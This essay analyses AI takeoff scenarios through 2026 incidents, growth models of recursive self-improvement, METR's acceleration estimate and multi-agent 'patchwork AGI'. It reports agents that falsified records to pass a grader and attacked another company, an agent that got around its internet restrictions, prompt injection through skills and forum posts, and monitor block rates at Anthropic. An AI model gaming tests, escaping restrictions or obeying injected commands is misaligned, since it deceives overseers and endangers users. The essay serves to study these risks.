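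The 50% describes a distance, not a probability, so it depends on the scale. Suppose, for illustration, that only the number of agents working together mattered, and that a takeover needed a million. Going from one agent to 1,200 would cover about 0.1% of the distance if every extra agent counted equally, but 51% if every tenfold increase counted equally (log 1,200 ÷ log 1,000,000). Cotra doesn't give a scale, and she writes that the incident "feels like" more than half. The number reflects how alarmed a well-informed investigator was, but readers can't check it.

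Her description of the change since early 2026 is well supported. One reader of the post listed ways AIs might defeat humanity, such as engineered diseases or an army of robots, and doubted that most would be available within six months. Another replied that the six months apply only to the first step, the rogue deployment, which matches the revised text. That answers the objection to the date, but the later steps still need evidence, and the events of July provide little.

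The motive is also uncertain. The July agents were trying to pass a test, and the investigators found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to hide from people. Cotra acknowledges that the agents weren't trying very hard to be sneaky or to plan for the long term, but she thinks they easily could have if they had been focused on fooling human investigators instead of an automatic grader. That is plausible, since some of their methods would have affected records that humans read. But falsifying records to pass a test is still some way from trying to keep running after the test ends.

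A third reader asked why OpenAI hadn't run the test on computers with no connection to the internet or to each other. This is a fair criticism of OpenAI, and better isolation would probably have prevented this attack. But isolation is a weaker answer to Cotra's broader worry, because companies want agents that can use the internet and work together, so they can't isolate them in ordinary use.

Jack Clark recommended both Cotra's post and Patel's article on the incident in *Import AI 471* (Clark, 2026). Cotra concluded that the next group of agents might cover its tracks better, so there may not be another warning this clear. The LessWrong post about OpenAI's failures says that outsiders know about these failures only because the agents attacked another company. Patel adds that something similar could have happened at other AI companies without an outside victim to report it. Neither has evidence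 of such a hidden attack, although Wijk and colleagues note reports of improvised message boards among other companies' agents.

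## Whether agent populations speed up AI development or only cause disorder

The OpenAI agents of July 2026 organised themselves to pass a test, and no account of the incident suggests that their work made any AI model more capable. A fast takeoff needs I. J. Good's feedback loop, in which machines design better machines, and a population of agents can be large, organised and destructive without contributing to it.

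### How strong the loop has to be

A simple growth model shows what the loop would have to achieve. Let A stand for the capability of AI software, measured by how little computing power it takes to train a model of a given ability. If developers come to need half as much, A has doubled. Let R stand for research effort. Ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so the model divides by A:

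growth rate of A = R^r ÷ A

Suppose a company doubles its research effort and keeps it at that level. Growth in capability, A, jumps by a factor of 2^r, then slows as A rises, and returns to its old rate once A is 2^r times as high. So r is the number of times capability doubles for each doubling of research effort.

Now suppose that AI systems do the research, so that effort rises in step with capability and R equals A. The formula becomes

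growth rate of A = A^(r − 1)

and everything depends on whether r is above or below 1. In this table, the first doubling takes a year.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.23 times as long | 6.5 years | 30 years |
| 1 | The same | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.87 times as long | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |

At r = 1.2, the doublings shorten so quickly that an infinite number would fit into less than eight years. Real systems would hit some limit well before that. The difference is easy to miss in the early years, though, because the second doubling takes about ten and a half months instead of twelve.

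The model generously assumes that effort rises in step with capability, so that software twice as efficient does twice as much research, and people, data and chips for experiments never run short. It also assumes that r stays fixed and that research gets harder in exact proportion to A, and either assumption could be false.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, replace the generous assumption with two quantities that researchers can try to measure:

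loop strength = r × (gain in research effort per unit of capability) × (gain in capability per unit of efficiency)

If the product is above 1, progress keeps accelerating even without more people or chips. They estimate r at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI, a research organisation, calculates from many benchmarks. On that scale the last term is about 6.5, so for the product to reach 1, each extra point on the index, which is the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, has to raise research effort by about 15% (1 ÷ 6.5).

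The best available estimate of loop strength is lower, at roughly 0.56. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. By spring 2026, staff at Anthropic estimated that Claude made them four times as productive, a gain of about 9% per point. A loop strength of 1 would have required an almost twelvefold gain over the same 16 points.

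Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. They add that AI's help with human tasks raises total research effort by less, since research needs chips as well as people. But an average over 16 points hides any recent rise, and they believe each new point is worth more than the last. They conclude that the loop doesn't yet sustain itself but seems to be getting stronger.

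It could also run for a while and then stall. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and that agents can improve only one of them. Even if they reduce that process's computing to nothing, the total falls by half, so A doubles once and stops. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts" and expect the largest gains where results are easy to check. Experiments may be a tighter limit, because agents with ten times as many ideas would still have to wait for chips to test them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 on experiments and other runs that never became products.

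### Thirty thousand agents at Anthropic

Agents working inside AI companies are the most likely to create a feedback loop in which AI systems help build better ones. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026 on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Moltbook has nearly a hundred times as many registered accounts, but Anthropic's agents work on the code and experiments behind later AI systems, and the company can use whatever succeeds.

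In September Anthropic published a prototype index of how much of this work Claude does. It uses a scale from Epoch AI:

| Level | What the AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL3, "collaborates", or higher | At least large parts of a task, under close human direction | Over 90% |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task from a general instruction, while a person supervises | 26% |
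| AL5, fully autonomous | Finds the problem, solves it and deploys the solution | None |

Anthropic estimates from internal records such as Slack messages that Claude leads 26% of its AI R&D work, up from less than 1% in February. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method for this index and that having AI judge AI-generated work is risky. Still, the index is an attempt to measure how much AI research is automated, which researchers badly need. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing data come mainly from capability benchmarks and may not reflect how much research companies have automated.

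However, the share of the work that AI does is not a measure of how much it speeds up development. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people at Anthropic now struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it. The company calls this a case of Amdahl's law, the principle that the steps nobody has sped up limit the gain from speeding up the rest.

A jump from 1% to 26% in the share of work Claude leads need not transform the pace of research. Suppose, using invented speeds, that this 26% takes a tenth of the time it used to, another 64% takes half the time, and the last 10% is unchanged. The total is then 0.026 + 0.32 + 0.10, or about 0.45 of the old time, so research goes about 2.2 times as fast. If Claude did its 26% instantly, the figure would rise only to 2.4. Code output can also overstate progress. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times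 as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but nobody claims that its models improved eight times as fast.

In an Anthropic experiment that somewhat resembled a small Moltbook, nine Claude agents worked on an AI research problem and shared their findings on a common forum, according to The Next Web. They closed 97% of the gap that the research was meant to close, while two human researchers closed 23%. This is a striking result from agents working to improve AI methods, but it doesn't show how much the forum contributed, because the comparison was with two people rather than with nine agents working separately.

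Moltbook's agents had no measurable research goal and no laboratory behind them. If one of them thought of a better way to train models, it would have no chips to test the idea on, and its post could affect the next Claude only if an unusually attentive human read it. This is why 30,000 agents in a company matter more for the speed of AI development than three million accounts on a forum.

### METR's estimate of the speed-up

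In the spring, the evidence for an acceleration was thin. Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made AI researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress a lot.

Later evidence points to a larger effect. METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and reported on 5 November. They found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR thinks the true multiple could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Anthropic's own benchmark index gives 1.9. An earlier figure of 1.7, in the company's report on its Haiku 5.5 model, left out newer models that METR could see.

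METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but considers that number very uncertain. By that estimate, if the company's pace rose from 1 to 2, it would have reached 1.2 without AI.

Anthropic's employees gave far higher numbers in informal Slack polls, where some estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because employees gave them little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company equally. Both are good reasons to distrust the fourfold figure in the earlier calculation too.

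METR's estimate has problems as well. The benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to check, so they may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential material from the report, also removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argued that explaining the speed-up would give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster. That's a reasonable argument for secrecy, but the secrecy leaves outsiders relying on METR's judgement.

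The pace of development may also double without continuing to accelerate, as when a company adopts a good tool and works twice as fast from then on. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes this from self-sustaining acceleration with a number like the R that determines whether a text spreads between agents. If an improvement in one generation of AI leads to a larger total improvement in the next, the number is above 1 and progress amplifies itself. Progress can be rapid while the number is below 1, and the number can pass 1 before anyone sees an acceleration.

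METR's finding and Cunningham's calculation are compatible, though not fully independent, since Cunningham works at METR. Together they suggest that agents in at least one laboratory are already speeding up AI development, but that this speedup probably isn't yet causing further speedups. METR found no evidence of an obstacle that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it said it had little confidence in that conclusion and had changed its mind about such obstacles several times during the review.

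### Training the next model on Moltbook

Moltbook could still affect future models if developers trained on its text. The forum is public, and companies collect much of their training data from the web. In principle, a new model could pick up agents' habits from the forum, and its agents would then repeat them there.

Brach and colleagues further trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, on about 232,000 Moltbook posts, at three strengths. They then gave it TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, in which the model has to pick the one true answer. They repeated the procedure with the same number of posts from a Reddit dataset. Before this further training, the model got 36.6% right.

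| Further training on | Light | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moltbook | 23.1% | 21.2% | 18.7% |
| Reddit | 20.9% | 21.3% | 21.4% |

Training on Moltbook's text roughly halved the model's score at the highest strength. Judging by the Reddit comparison, most of the damage seems to come from training on social media of any kind, rather than on text written by agents in particular.

Brach and colleagues also asked another model to rate the answers from 1 to 100 for alignment, meaning roughly whether they were safe and well-intentioned. The average fell from 93 to 80 after medium training on Moltbook and to 75 after medium training on Reddit. Calling this a consistent decline, as they do, goes too far, because the margins of error after medium training were 15 points or more and the strongest training on Moltbook gave 92.5, almost the same as no training.

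The experiment is also far harsher than anything likely to happen by accident. The posts contain about 23 million words and symbols, which would be about two parts in a million in a training set of ten trillion. Moltbook's text might be copied more widely than its size suggests, since agents linked to the site itself 13,352 times in twelve days, more than to any other domain. Even so, this loop would make the next model slightly worse, and a takeoff requires models to improve.

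Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI systems could help design reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks for models. Developers have more use for these tasks than for agents' forum posts, because a good task contributes to the next model in a way that no post does. This work would depend on agents inside companies.

### Disorder without better models

Agents can do a great deal of damage without improving. OpenClaw's skills are an obvious weakness, because an agent that follows one has access to its owner's files and accounts. Someone who wants to steal passwords can publish a skill that claims to organise a calendar but also tells the agent to send certain files elsewhere. These instructions may be in plain English instead of code, so a scanner that looks for known malicious programs can miss them. The lobster church's install command was a comparatively harmless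 example of how much power a skill can have.

Agents can also pick up hostile instructions from an ordinary post, because a language model cannot always distinguish its owner's orders from the other text it reads. If a post contains a command disguised as a system message, some agents will obey it, and some may pass it on.

Brach and colleagues found that some of Moltbook's agents had, without being attacked, publicly posted passwords, access keys and the secret phrases that unlock cryptocurrency wallets. The researchers masked sensitive or personal material in more than 11,000 text fields, or 0.47% of the total. That count includes names, contact details and false alarms, so the number that exposed a working password is much smaller. Even without these posts, outsiders could have obtained every agent's access key from the forum's open database.

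The agents that speed up research also cause security problems. Anthropic says a monitor checks every action of its research and engineering agents before it takes effect. In August, the agents made more than a billion decisions, and the monitor blocked over 21,000 of them, or about one in 47,000. Some of these were surely false alarms. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated checks, and people review about 50 of the most serious, or roughly one flagged transcript in 2,000.

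The same agents can both speed up AI development and cause disorder, because a company that relies on tens of thousands of them gets faster research and more opportunities for something to go wrong. Anthropic estimated that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in one week of July went to safety work. It calls the estimate conservative and notes that some safety research depends more on people than on computing power.

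### When incidents slow development

Disorder can also slow AI development. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, as Axios reported in August, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. On 20 September an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got around its internet restrictions. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI then announced a pause in training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

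Short pauses don't cancel a large speed-up. If a company working at twice its old pace stops for two weeks, it needs only two more weeks to reach the point where the old pace would have taken it. METR's review of Anthropic covered part of the period of these pauses and still found that the pace had doubled. A long halt could cancel the speed-up, especially if several companies stopped together.

ETV Bharat reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on 12 September for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. According to The Next Web, Anthropic had already proposed a verifiable worldwide mechanism for slowing or pausing the most advanced AI development. OpenAI wrote in its September statement on automating research that it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and that rapid self-improvement isn't necessarily a goal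 to pursue.

Disorder can prompt a pause in AI development only if people notice the incidents. If an agent quietly weakened a company's tests, there might be no pause, and the research would continue at full speed with a hidden fault. Disorder is therefore not a reliable check on a takeoff.

### General intelligence made of many agents

So far the loop has run through better models, but a population of agents could also become far more capable even if no single agent in it does. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear in a network of agents that each fall short of it. They call this the "patchwork AGI hypothesis".

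According to the paper, the most powerful model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses use cheaper specialists. These have different tools and training, and common technical standards let them find one another and pass work along. In the paper's example, one agent has to produce a financial report. It gets a second agent to search for company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to run the calculations, then writes up the results. Together they can produce a report that none of them could have produced alone.

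The change might come gradually, as the network acquires skills, or suddenly, when someone introduces a better program for assigning tasks. It might also go unnoticed, because there would be no single new system to test. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose watching for groups that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone, in enough fields to count as general. They would still call the network a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if it included people but the agents set the goals and hired those people only for narrow jobs.

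Tomašev and colleagues' hypothesis is a more careful version of Alex Tabarrok's claim that superintelligence is a network. Tabarrok thought he saw it emerging on Moltbook, while Tomašev and colleagues write about large future networks and accept that these will stay sparse if agents remain costly to deploy. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) has since adopted the hypothesis as a reason to monitor groups of agents as well as individual ones. Such monitoring makes sense even if the hypothesis is only fairly likely.

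The financial example is weaker than it looks. One model with a search tool, a document reader and permission to run code could write the same report. The four agents need each other because each has only one tool. They differ in access more than in ability, and a developer can change their access in the settings.

Single agents have also improved quickly. When the paper appeared, most models' time horizons on software tasks were under three hours, which the paper cited as one sign that AI's skills were uneven. By May 2026, METR had estimated one model's time horizon at 16 hours or more. If one system keeps learning to do what previously took several, a single model may reach general intelligence before any network does. Better agents also make a better network, so this objection concerns which comes first. It doesn't affect the argument about cost, since specialists may stay cheaper even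 when a general model can do everything.

The evidence from agent populations is mixed. Brach and colleagues found little sign of collective intelligence on Moltbook, although thousands of owners had given their agents different tools, files and characters. The July agents probably achieved things together that none could have achieved alone, but nearly all of them were copies of one model. The best example of a capable group therefore owed little to the complementary skills at the centre of the hypothesis, and more to a shared task and to agents that could take over each other's unfinished work. The group also worked on only one kind of problem, which is far short of general intelligence.

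Tomašev and colleagues propose containing such networks with several layers of protection, including separation from the open internet, checks on each agent, live monitoring and outside regulation. They note that this works well only if the layers fail for different reasons. Suppose each of four layers misses one attack in ten. One attack in 10,000 gets through if the failures are independent, but as many as one in ten could get through if all four layers rely on the same model and share its blind spots.

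A patchwork would amount to a takeoff only if it went on to improve itself. The paper mentions this possibility, in which a network keeps optimising its own parts and structure until it becomes superintelligent. Agents could do some of that without training a new model, by writing better tools or dividing tasks more effectively. But reorganising a fixed set of models probably runs into diminishing returns quite soon. To keep improving, the network would need better models, and therefore the chips and experiments that AI companies control.
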